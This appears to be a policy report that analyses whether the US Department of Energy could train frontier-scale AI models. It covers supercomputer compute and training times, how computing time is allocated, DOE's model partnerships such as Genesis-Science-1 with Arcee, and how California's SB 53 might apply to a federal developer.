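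The advertised figure for Solstice has since gone up. According to Nvidia, Ian Buck, one of its vice presidents, said at a public event in May 2026 that Solstice would use 100,000 next-generation Vera Rubin chips and reach 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaFLOP per second per chip. Nvidia's preliminary specifications give about 4 petaFLOP per second for dense 16-bit arithmetic, so converting the advertised figure to dense 16-bit performance now means dividing by 12 or 13 instead of 8. Most of the improvement between generations is in 4-bit arithmetic, which helps more with running models than with training them.

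Buck also said that 5,000 exaflops was five times the entire TOP500 list combined. He must have been converting the other machines' speeds to some low-precision figure. TOP500 (2026) lists its leader, the Chinese system LineShine, at 2.2 exaFLOP per second, and all 500 machines together come to a few tens of exaFLOP per second. Those figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, which Solstice can't do at anything like 5,000 exaflops, so it would be meaningless to compare them directly and conclude that Solstice is more than a hundred times as fast as the whole list.

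### Days to the threshold and beyond

The next table applies the formula to a run of 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 (the largest publicly known run), and Anthropic's next big run, which Nesov guesses will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

| Machine | Assumed utilisation | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 1.5 × 10^27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 35% | 228 days | 3.1 years | 9.4 years |
| Aurora | 35% | 113 days | 1.6 years | 4.7 years |
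| El Capitan | 35% | 76 days | 1.0 year | 3.1 years |
| Equinox | 40% | 116 days | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Solstice, as first planned (Blackwell) | 40% | 12 days | 58 days | 174 days |
| Solstice, as now planned (Vera Rubin) | 40% | 7 days | 36 days | 109 days |

Any of the three large existing machines could reach frontier scale within a year, but none could match Grok 4's training compute in a reasonable time. Companies rarely spend more than a few months on one training run, because a model that took much longer would fall behind models trained later with better chips and methods.

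The utilisation figures are assumptions, and those for the older machines are generous. The best published result for a language model on a large part of Frontier was 22%, at which the 228 days of training would become 363. A weather model reached 37% across nearly all of Aurora, but no language model has been trained at close to that scale there. Nobody has published a figure for language-model training on El Capitan. The 40% assumed for Equinox and Solstice is safer, because many companies train on similar Nvidia hardware and the software is mature.

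Equinox would have 1.7 times Frontier's 16-bit speed with about an eighth as many processors. Engineers would therefore need fewer copies of a model to use the whole machine, so they could keep the batch of text below the critical size that limited the runs on Aurora. They would also have fewer parts to keep working.

These times cover only the final training run. If a laboratory divided its research compute as the companies in Epoch AI's comparison did, the times would at least double. Equinox would then need most of a year to produce one model at the threshold, and Solstice would need a few weeks.

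Solstice is also the only machine on the list that DOE could use to attempt the largest models its partners have mentioned. According to Tom's Hardware, the Argonne systems are meant to build AI simulation models with three trillion parameters. Training a model that uses all of those parameters on every token, with 20 training tokens per parameter, would take about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, or 78 days on the Vera Rubin version of Solstice. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size with 150 billion active parameters, trained on the same text, would take 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Solstice could train it in four days, and the model would be below the American threshold.

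### Failures over a long run

The formula assumes no failures, but Meta had 419 in 54 days on 16,000 processors. If Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips fail at the same rate, a run on all of Equinox would stop about every five hours, and a run on all of Solstice about every 30 minutes.

Each failure wastes the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time it takes to restart. If engineers save a checkpoint every five minutes and can restart in another five, an average failure wastes 7.5 minutes. That comes to 2.5% of the run on Equinox, a minor loss, but 25% on Solstice. If the restart took 12.5 minutes, the time Argonne needed to copy its software to 4,096 Aurora nodes, Solstice would lose half its time. A job that hung unnoticed for half an hour, as one did on Aurora, would be worse still, because another failure would be expected on Solstice by then.

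Companies handle failures with spare processors, faster detection and software that keeps running when some chips fail. A laboratory could also use only part of the machine. A fifth of Solstice, or 20,000 chips, could perform 10^26 operations in 36 days, with a failure about every two and a half hours and roughly 5% of the time lost. The rest of the machine would be free for other work, so there would be little reason to use all of Solstice for a run at the 10^26 threshold.

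The older machines have more parts for the same amount of computing and would have to run for longer. Frontier could easily have several thousand failures in 228 days. Training could continue through them, but only with the kind of automatic recovery that Argonne was still building in mid-2026.

### Where Solstice will go, who pays and who uses it

Argonne National Laboratory plans to put both Solstice and Equinox on its campus. Equinox is to go in the existing computing building, but Argonne names no building for Solstice. According to Tom's Hardware, Solstice was to be a 200-megawatt system. That is about five times the power Aurora drew during its TOP500 test, so Argonne will need a new data centre and much more electricity. The 200-megawatt figure was for a version with Blackwell chips. The plan now uses Vera Rubin chips, which draw more power each, so the figure has probably risen.

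Solstice has no public delivery date. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted this in October 2025, and the later switch to newer chips suggests that the partners had not yet bought the hardware. DOE, Nvidia and Oracle have not published what Solstice will cost or how they will divide the bill. The announcement, Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, describes a model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". Supply Chain Connect's *NVIDIA & Oracle Team Up to Build AI Supercomputer* adds that the partnership will include industry "use cases", so companies expect to help pay for the machine and run their own work on it.

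The AMD deal may show how this works. A DOE official told Reuters in October 2025 that the department would host those computers, the companies would provide the machines and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Arena Physica, a private company that develops AI models of electromagnetic fields for chip and antenna design, plans to train its next model on Lux with AMD, according to EconoTimes' *Arena Physica Plans Heaviside Training on AMD-Powered Lux* (2026). The company has not disclosed how much computing time it will get.

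Even if companies took most of Solstice, DOE could still train a frontier-scale model on the rest. With half of the machine, the government could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. With 10%, it would need 72 days, which is still less time than all of El Capitan would need. The terms of the sharing arrangement matter more for DOE's control over training. Oracle mainly sells cloud computing, and Tom's Hardware reported that it was unclear whether Oracle would manage the machines. If it does, DOE could depend on a company's staff to schedule a long run, secure the model's weights, and stop the training if something went wrong. A company could also use its share of the time to train its own frontier-scale model at a national laboratory, and the published terms do not specify whether DOE would have any responsibility for that model.

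According to the Argonne announcement, Equinox and Solstice will let scientists "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". The announcement also names Megatron-Core, Nvidia's software for splitting a model across many chips. Using that software would spare Argonne much of the work of adapting and maintaining training programs for Intel's processors.

### How Solstice compares with company data centres

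The Vera Rubin version of Solstice would equal about 400,000 Nvidia H100s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and the Blackwell version about 250,000. When xAI trained Grok 4 in 2025, its data centre in Memphis had around 200,000 processors, most of them from the H100's generation. Solstice would have been one of the largest AI machines in the world in the summer of that year.

It now looks doubtful that Solstice will remain among the most powerful AI systems for years, as HotHardware predicted in October 2025 that it probably would. If the largest AI data centres keep growing at the rate Epoch AI estimates, every seven months of delay would halve Solstice's size relative to theirs, and a two-year delay would cut it by a factor of about eleven.

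In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is 50 times the power planned for Solstice. The figure almost certainly describes the finished campus, which will take years to build, and companies use much of their capacity to serve customers rather than train models. It seems that with Solstice, DOE could train models at the legal threshold fairly often and match the largest runs of 2025, but still could not keep up with the companies' biggest runs for long.

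### How scientists get time on Frontier and Aurora

No project at Oak Ridge or Argonne has ever had anything like 228 days of a whole machine. Argonne's facility alone takes applications from researchers anywhere in the world, according to ALCF (2024). Three programmes divide up the hours on Frontier and Aurora:

- **INCITE** gives out about 60%. The two facilities run it together, with an annual competition open to universities, companies and laboratories. Outside scientists judge the research, and specialists check that the software can use a large part of the machine. Projects can last up to three years but have to renew their time annually.
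- **ALCC**, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, gives out about 20%. The Office of Science's computing programme, ASCR, selects projects that serve DOE's own priorities.
- **The director's reserve** is roughly the remaining 20%. Facility managers use it for urgent work, for new users who are preparing their software, and for projects of strategic interest to the laboratory.

A node-hour on Frontier supplies about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP at 35% utilisation, so a million node-hours supply about 2 × 10^24. A frontier-scale run would need 52 million node-hours. Frontier has 9,472 nodes and could supply at most 83 million node-hours a year, even with no downtime for maintenance. The run would therefore take 62% of a year's capacity, slightly more than all INCITE projects on Frontier receive together.

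Ordinary awards are far smaller. INCITE had 34 projects on Aurora in January 2025. Even if the machine never stopped, dividing 60% of its hours equally among them would give each project 1.6 million node-hours. At 35% utilisation, that is enough to train a model with 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/18 of frontier scale. Some projects get several times as much as others, but none gets eighteen times the average.

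The queue is another obstacle. Under Frontier's 12-hour limit for large jobs, a 228-day run would need 456 consecutive jobs, with no other user's job in between. Oak Ridge would have to lift the limit and set aside a block of nodes for the whole run.

### Giving one model priority

DOE could free the hours by reallocating ALCC time and the facility directors' reserves, without changing INCITE. The directors control their own reserves, and ASCR decides on ALCC awards. Both report ultimately to the Office of Science, which Darío Gil oversees, so Gil or the Secretary of Energy could direct these hours towards a single model.

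ALCC and the director's reserve together have about 33 million node-hours a year on Frontier, which would supply 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Aurora's nodes are faster, so the same run would take only about 29 million node-hours there, or 31% of the year. The two programmes have about 37 million node-hours on Aurora. On paper, then, DOE could train a frontier-scale model on roughly 3,300 Aurora nodes over a year without using INCITE's share. The margin would be very small, and the run would no longer fit if utilisation were 25% instead of 35%.

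Taking INCITE's share would be harder. A 2004 law on high-end computing requires DOE to give researchers access to its leadership machines on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis. A model picked by the Secretary would fit badly with that rule, though DOE could perhaps hold a competition designed for a very large training run. The consortium that the White House and DOE set up in 2020 to respond to the COVID-19 pandemic is a partial precedent. It gave researchers quick access to supercomputers, including Summit at Oak Ridge, but the work used a limited share of the machines, was spread across many teams, and addressed an undisputed emergency.

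Training a frontier-scale model would take computing time from other scientists. Frontier and Aurora users simulate fusion plasmas, the climate, new materials, nuclear reactors and exploding stars. Many have built their research around these machines, and a university group that lost its award would usually have nowhere else to run the same calculation. According to Zhang, the Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Taking most of Frontier's time from researchers would be at odds with that goal unless the resulting model was much more useful to them than the ones they could already rent from companies.

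NNSA could approve a long training run on El Capitan without outside users competing for the time. But a 76-day run would take a fifth of the machine's year, and the weapons laboratories need that time for simulations that support their annual assessment of the stockpile. The laboratories would have to judge the model more valuable than the simulations it displaced. They would also have to train it inside a classified network, which most people with the needed expertise could not access.

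DOE could most easily dedicate a machine to one project when the machine is new, before scientists depend on it. Livermore did this on a small scale when it used El Capitan to predict protein structures before moving the machine to classified work. If Argonne used Equinox to train one model for the machine's first four months, no researcher would lose computing time already awarded. But Argonne is preparing thousands of researchers to use Equinox and Solstice, and they will presumably want to start as soon as they can.

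### People who have trained models at this scale

The laboratories would need experienced staff as well as machine time. Meta credits more than 500 people in its paper on the Llama 3 models, and DeepSeek lists about 200 for DeepSeek-V3. Many of them worked on data, evaluation or later training rather than pretraining, but a developer needs those people too. Stevens's estimate that FASST would need 2,000 more staff covered more than one model and does not look too high by comparison.

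The larger problem is probably finding people with the right experience. Nearly everyone who has run training at 10^26 FLOP works for a few companies, which pay far more than a laboratory can and keep many of their methods secret. A laboratory can offer other attractions, such as the freedom to publish and access to unusual scientific data. It could also borrow engineers from Nvidia, which trains large models of its own.

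Laboratory staff could learn much of the rest by training progressively larger models. The longest AuroraGPT run used about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold, and going from there to 10^26 in one step would be reckless. Training one model at 10^24 and another at 10^25 first would be much safer, and would take Equinox only about 13 days in total. But each step could easily take a team six months or more, because the team would have to prepare more data, find the new faults that appear at each scale, and test the result before going on.

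### Apertus, a public model on a public machine

Switzerland has gone further with less hardware. In September 2025 two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a pair of open-weight language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

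This is about 1/16 of frontier scale, but about 40 times the compute used for Huginn and nearly 70 times that of the longest AuroraGPT run. The computer, Alps, has about 10,700 Nvidia GH200 processors and three-quarters of Frontier's dense 16-bit speed. All three of DOE's big existing machines are faster than Alps.

The Swiss team used up to 4,096 processors at a time and about 6 million processor-hours in all, which implies a utilisation of around 30%. Those processor-hours were about 6% of what Alps could supply in a year. The Swiss differed in having decided in advance to concentrate their effort. A national programme, the Swiss AI Initiative, began with 10 million processor-hours on Alps for open AI models, and researchers at the two universities pooled their work on one family of models. The Swiss team also had Nvidia processors, for which most training software already existed.

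On several tests of general knowledge, Apertus performed about as well as Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was more than a year older, but it trailed the best open-weight models of the time. Its developers gave priority to openness and published the training data and code along with the weights. They also respected website owners' requests to be left out of the training data, and covered more than a thousand languages.

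At 35% utilisation, the same run would take about 1.8 million node-hours on Aurora. That is close to the average INCITE award there, by the generous estimate above, so a shortage of machine time can't fully explain why Argonne has not trained a model of this size. Problems with Intel's processors and the small number of experienced staff probably explain much of the rest. Equinox would remove the processor problem and could repeat the Apertus run in about a week.

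## Models built with companies, including Genesis-Science-1

DOE can use an AI model without pretraining it. It can buy access to a company's model, run a company's weights on its own machines, tune a company's model for its own work, or commission a new one. Since 2025 it has done or planned all four, and in each case companies do most or all of the expensive pretraining.

### Buying access

When a laboratory buys access to a model, the model stays on the company's servers and staff send it questions over a network. This is the quickest arrangement to set up. In February 2025, a one-day trial called the AI Jam gave about a thousand scientists from nine laboratories access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Google is giving tens of thousands of laboratory staff a year of Gemini for Government, a version of its AI service for public agencies. The offer covers operations and management teams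 as well as researchers. After the year ends, the laboratories will presumably have to start paying or give up tools that many people have come to rely on.

In December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations that wanted to take part in the Genesis Mission, including leading AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers. The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which normally record an intention to cooperate without committing money or computing time, so a signed agreement is weak evidence that a company is providing the laboratories with anything.

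A company that sells access to a model keeps control of it and can update it, retire it or refuse certain requests. A scientist who wants to repeat an analysis three years later may find that the model no longer exists.

### Running a company's weights

In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its o-series models on Venado, an Nvidia-based supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three NNSA laboratories. The o-series models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network, so weapons scientists can put secret data into the model without sending anything to OpenAI, even though OpenAI has never published the weights.

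Other laboratories run models whose weights are public. Argonne's inference service runs such language models, and Meta describes Genesis Mission projects at Lawrence Berkeley that use its image models Segment Anything and DINO. Meta cannot take back models that a laboratory has already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* that Meta had backed off open-weight models by 2025, and that Arcee AI, now DOE's partner on Genesis-Science-1, saw an opening as a result.

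### Tuning a company's model

*Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet from the US Department of Energy (DOE), describes a plan for DOE to get most of its general-purpose AI from industry and pretrain narrow models itself. The team is to deliver "tuned frontier reasoning models" for DOE and NNSA, and agents built on the best reasoning models from American companies. The laboratories would adapt and train specialised models using simulations and experimental data from fields such as chemistry and materials.

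The fact sheet does not name the companies or specify who would hold the tuned weights. A laboratory could upload examples to a company's service, which would tune the model and keep the weights. Alternatively, the company could give the laboratory the weights to tune on its own machine. For classified weapons data, only the second arrangement seems realistic.

AstroMLab's work on Llama showed that tuning is cheap. But tuning can also weaken a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests, even when the new training examples are harmless, so DOE could not rely on safety tests that the company ran beforehand. The models team plans to test each model's safety, robustness and scientific validity, and to keep a searchable repository with a descriptive card for every model, agent and dataset.

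### How Arcee and the laboratories are building Genesis-Science-1

Arcee and DOE announced Genesis-Science-1 (GS1) on July 22, 2026. Arcee, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, adapted other developers' models until it began training its own in 2025. On August 7, DOE launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a programme for a series of open-weight scientific models, the first of which is GS1 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026).

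The work proceeds roughly as follows, going by DOE's contribution portal and Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*:

1. Universities, laboratories, companies and non-profits describe what they could contribute, on a portal that Argonne hosts. They send only a description at this stage and propose their own terms of use.
2. Reviewers put each offer through five checks: scientific fit, rights and handling, whether experts and evaluations are ready, technical integration, and final selection. DOE governs the process, with advice from universities, laboratories and industry.
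3. Material from DOE itself also has to pass the department's release review before it enters the programme.
4. Arcee secures the computing power, prepares the training data and pretrains the model.
5. Arcee turns approved DOE material into "workbenches", simulated research jobs on which the model practises.
6. Laboratory scientists define representative tasks, design evaluations and judge whether the model's results are sound.
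7. Arcee releases the weights, a technical report and some public demonstrations.

DOE can contribute most to the workbenches. One might contain an old Fortran program, a half-finished simulation and several conflicting logs. The model has to choose which result to trust, what to test next and whether to restart the simulation. Tests and scoring guides written by experts then grade the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the successful choices more likely. Scientists rarely publish their failed runs and compiler errors, so a company cannot easily collect them from the web.

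It is less clear how much the laboratories influence pretraining. According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company is building GS1 on its next generation of Trinity models, which it would presumably be developing anyway. Arcee first asked for pretraining material by August 20, and the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) portal later gave contributors until August 28, two weeks after applications closed, so only collections that were nearly ready could have made the first round. The portal also invites material for the later stages of pretraining, and most of DOE's data was probably added then, after Arcee had chosen the model's design and main body of text. If so, GS1 is somewhere between a commissioned model and a heavily tuned one.

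Laboratories will run GS1 inside what Arcee calls a governed execution system. Approved tools run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can affect. The system records every prompt, tool call, code change and dataset so another researcher can check how the model reached a conclusion. People must approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and GS1 will not have blanket access to DOE's computers.

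These controls are sensible, but they belong to the software around the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can run GS1 without them. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* accepts that open weights do not remove the need for sandboxing, permissions and audit logs, and leaves the institution using the model to enforce them. This arrangement works for Argonne but not for a user who wants to cause harm, so public release should be judged by what the model can do without a sandbox. DOE and Arcee describe the scientific evaluation of GS1 in some detail, but they do not describe any tests for dangerous abilities that it must pass before release.

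### Its size and status

Arcee describes GS1 as "trillion-parameter-class". It has not announced the number of active parameters or training tokens, so any figure for the training compute is a guess.

Arcee's last large model is a good starting point. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, which Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens:

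6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 14 times the compute of AuroraGPT's longest run and 1/75 of frontier scale. If GS1 had a trillion parameters and kept the same proportion of them active, it would have about 33 billion active parameters. Another model of this size, MAI-Thinking-1 from Microsoft AI (2026), has 35 billion. The last three rows below assume that Arcee trains GS1 on 25 trillion tokens. All the GS1 rows are hypothetical.

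| Case | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trinity Large (actual) | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1/75 |
| GS1 as a scaled-up Trinity Large | 33 billion | 17 trillion | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1/30 |
| GS1, somewhat larger | 40 billion | 25 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 1/17 |
| GS1 at the European threshold | 67 billion | 25 trillion | 10^25 | 1/10 |
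| GS1 at frontier scale | 667 billion | 25 trillion | 10^26 | 1 |

GS1 is very unlikely to reach 10^26 FLOP, because that would require two-thirds of its parameters to be active on every token. It could reach 10^25 FLOP more easily than the table's figures imply, because they leave out reinforcement learning, and training a model on long research tasks takes a lot of compute. If Arcee used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining in the 40-billion-parameter case, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

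Arcee's funding also suggests that a run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP is more likely than one of 10^26 FLOP. At the same rental price, the smaller run would cost about $8 million and the larger about $140 million. Arcee raised at least $150 million in September 2026, according to Garfinkle's source, and plans to spend it on new models and products as well as on its partnership with DOE. The larger run would take nearly the whole sum.

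As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Arcee had released GS1. The company had promised it for "later this year", so it had less than four weeks left. In August, FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* described the model as under development. A version of Arcee AI's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, no older than mid-September offered only Trinity models and listed GS1 as an announcement. Arcee may still finish on time, but nobody outside the project can yet judge the model's quality.

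### What Arcee had that Argonne lacked

DOE had enough computing power without Arcee's. At 35% utilisation, all of Aurora could perform 6 × 10^24 operations in about a week. But the laboratories lacked a team that had recently trained a large language model to completion.

Arcee tested its data, design and software on Trinity models with 6 billion and 26 billion parameters before training the 400-billion-parameter one. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, reports that everything Arcee built in 2025 cost about $20 million, including salaries. That is less than the $30 million Argonne received for ModCon, according to Zhang (2025) in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*.

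Arcee also had training faults like those at Argonne, but overcame them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router has to spread tokens fairly evenly among the experts. The usual method raises or lowers each expert's priority by a fixed amount after each step, so the priorities keep overshooting and never settle. Early runs of Trinity Large were unstable, and Sirovatka and colleagues suspected this was one of the reasons. They made each correction shrink as the imbalance shrank. The final run had no sudden jumps in loss over 17 trillion tokens. It used the Muon optimiser, as did a much smaller Argonne model whose training went wrong after 1.1 trillion tokens.

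Trinity Large trained on up to 134 million tokens per batch, about eight times the largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of in 2023. If models can train well with such large batches, that would ease the main obstacle to training one model across all of Frontier or Aurora, two of DOE's older machines. However, Arcee needed only 2,048 Nvidia B300s, so it has not tested this on anything like that scale.

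Arcee also monitored training more closely, with an alarm that went off if no training step finished within three minutes, compared with the half-hour wait on Aurora. Like Argonne, Arcee uses a modified version of torchtitan, so the laboratory should be able to copy some of these methods easily.

### Reflection AI

In May 2026, two months before the GS1 announcement, DOE made a separate arrangement with Reflection AI, a New York company that also builds open-weight models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reports that Reflection will supply models that DOE can customise with its own data, and will use DOE's computing power as its models spread through Genesis projects. The Reflection announcement calls the company the "foundational intelligence layer" for all 17 laboratories. That sounds like the role DOE has since given GS1, and the open models portal listed Arcee as its only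 partner in September. The two arrangements may be meant to complement each other, or DOE may want more than one supplier.

Reflection had no public frontier model when it made the agreement. It introduced its first, Beam, with 501 billion parameters, in October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters*). It published the weights and post-training recipes that month (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). The forecasting company FutureSearch describes Beam as a quick preview that took under four weeks to train on fairly modest compute. A larger model is reportedly due in early 2027.

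The phrase about using DOE's computing power could mean that Reflection will only run and adapt its models on laboratory machines, which would make DOE a customer that provides its own hardware. It could also mean that Reflection will pretrain its next model there, in which case DOE would be supplying the most expensive input to a commercial product. Reflection may not need this help, since Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reports that it has billion-dollar agreements for computing elsewhere.

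### Why DOE might want its own model

DOE argues that laboratories should hold a model's weights because they may need to run it on their own infrastructure, keep one version for years, adapt it to a specialised field and avoid permanent dependence on a company's service. Almost the same wording appears in Arcee's announcement, so the argument is partly a supplier's case for its own product, though some of it is persuasive.

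Keeping a fixed version of a model is important for science. If a laboratory uses a model to analyse ten years of experiments and the company changes the model in year four, researchers may not be able to tell a change in the data from a change in the model. The laboratory can avoid this by storing a copy or by having a contract that obliges the company to keep the old version running, but the contract works only while the company is willing to honour it and stays in business.

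Secrecy is a weaker reason to prefer an open model. It rules out ordinary cloud services for much of NNSA's work, but a company can install a closed model inside a classified network, as OpenAI did on Venado. This gives DOE the copy it needs without releasing the model to the public.

Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, argues that scientists need to be able to adapt a model and take it apart to understand it. He told Axios, "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model." This is too strong, because a chemist can use a closed model to write code or suggest an experiment and then check the result in the usual way, just as chemists use instruments whose software they have never seen. Laskin is right that researchers with the weights can do more, such as retraining the model on unusual data or measuring its internal activity to find out why it gave an answer. But measuring internal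 activity is difficult, and few chemists or physicists will attempt it.

The quality of these models is a drawback. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Garfinkle that the United States is "far ahead in closed source" and that his company is trying to catch up with GLM Flash, one of the lighter models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 11% chance of leading one well-known ranking of open-weight models at any point before 2028. Scientists choosing between a permanent copy of a weaker model and temporary use of a much stronger one will usually want the stronger one. Companies also replace their models every few months, and DOE would have to pay for a new training run each time to keep up.

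A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut off abusive users. Once DOE and Arcee publish GS1's weights, nobody can do this for downloaded copies. DOE's laboratories could benefit from GS1 even if the weights stayed private, but DOE wants to publish them because it hopes universities and companies will build on them.

DOE also does not need to have a model trained in order to hold one, since a laboratory could store a published Llama or Trinity model tomorrow. Commissioning a model makes sense if DOE needs abilities that no published model has, such as repairing old simulation code, or wants to know exactly what went into the training. It also gives some protection if another company does what Meta did. The models team plans to use industry's best models for general reasoning and train specialised ones itself. That seems the better use of limited money, with GS1 as modest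 insurance.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who decides how the government may use a model. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused to accept restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal court in California later ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld another in September, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

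The President's order covered DOE, although DOE was not a party to the dispute. Anthropic was one of the 24 organisations in the December agreements, and Lawrence Livermore had arranged in 2025 to offer Claude to its whole staff of about 10,000. A team there that had built its software around Claude could have lost access to it because of a disagreement about weapons unrelated to the team's research.

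Having several suppliers, and software that works with any of them, would protect DOE against this sort of interruption better than holding its own model weights. Holding weights would not have helped much here, because the order to stop came from the government, and the President could still have forbidden Livermore to use its own copy of Claude. It would protect DOE if a supplier withdrew a model, changed it or refused certain uses.

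The dispute also shows a drawback to ending a government's dependence on a company, because Anthropic's conditions were a check on how officials used a powerful model. With open weights, DOE or any other agency could train away a model's refusals without asking anyone, and only the law and the government's own rules would limit how it then used the model.

### Who is the developer?

It is more useful to ask who chose GS1's data, who supplied the computing power, who controlled the training and who decides on release than to label it "DOE's model" or "Arcee's model". AI laws define "developer" in different ways, but any definition would have to be applied to these facts.

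| Arrangement | Chose the data | Supplied training compute | Controlled training | Decides on release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini for laboratory staff | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| OpenAI's model on Venado | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Company model tuned by DOE | Company, then DOE | Company, plus a little from DOE | Company, then DOE | Depends on the licence |
| Reflection's models | Reflection | Reflection, possibly DOE in future | Reflection | Reflection |
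| GS1 | Mainly Arcee, with DOE and other contributors | Arcee | Arcee | Arcee carries it out; DOE's say is unpublished |
| AuroraGPT | Argonne | DOE | Argonne | Argonne and DOE |

The first two rows are simple, since DOE only uses the models. AuroraGPT is nearly as simple, apart from the division between DOE and the contractor that runs Argonne. A tuned model is harder because, if a company's model was safe and DOE's extra training made it dangerous, it would be odd to hold the company responsible, even though it had done over 99% of the computation.

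Most of the evidence points to Arcee as the developer of GS1. It designs the model, runs the training and prepares the release. Several details could change that conclusion, however. "Securing" compute does not necessarily mean paying for it, and the programme has invited infrastructure providers to offer more. Neither DOE nor Arcee has announced whether the department is paying for the work. Other companies may also be involved, as they were with Arcee's Trinity Large. DatologyAI curated all of that model's pretraining data and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of it, and Prime Intellect managed the computers.

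DOE does more than an ordinary customer. Its scientists set the tasks on which Arcee trains the model, which helps determine what it becomes good at. If the agreement also lets DOE stop the training or block the release, the model is being trained under DOE's direction and the department is in effect a developer, regardless of who owns the chips. If DOE can only offer advice and data, it is closer to a named contributor. The terms that settle this are unpublished. They would also determine whether Arcee could release GS1 anyway if final tests found a dangerous ability.

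## Which AI safety laws would reach a federal developer

Suppose UChicago Argonne LLC, the company that runs Argonne for DOE, uses slightly more than 10^26 FLOP on a DOE computer to train a general-purpose language model and publishes the weights. DOE assigned the project and approved the release, and a partner company such as Arcee may have helped. People in California, New York and Europe can download the model as easily as people in Illinois, where Argonne is.

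Three states and the European Union now have laws for developers of frontier-scale AI models. The state laws as worded cover the contractor, but the Constitution probably stops states from enforcing them against federal work at a federal laboratory. A partner company working in its own facilities has no such protection. The EU's rules explicitly cover public agencies, though the EU would struggle to collect a fine from one. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to test these models or report on them.

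### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

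SB 53 does not define "person". California courts generally assume that such words exclude government bodies unless a statute says otherwise. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), for example, the state's Supreme Court held that school districts were not "persons" under the California False Claims Act. DOE is therefore probably outside SB 53. UChicago Argonne and Arcee are clearly persons because they are private companies.

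California's SB 53 could apply to some of the state's national laboratories and not others. A private company runs Lawrence Livermore, but the University of California, a state institution, runs Lawrence Berkeley and could argue that it is not a "person" under the law. The legislature considered national laboratories when it wrote SB 53, which lets their representatives join a consortium planning a public computing cluster, but the law's definitions neither include nor exempt them.

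The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenues. UChicago Argonne would probably qualify, because DOE pays it more than $1 billion a year to run the laboratory. The company could argue that reimbursed costs are not revenue, but the University of Chicago, which counts as an affiliate because it controls the company, takes in far more than $500 million by itself. Arcee is almost certainly below the threshold.

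| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a report with each new model, covering its intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Every frontier developer |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic risks | Every frontier developer |
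| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |

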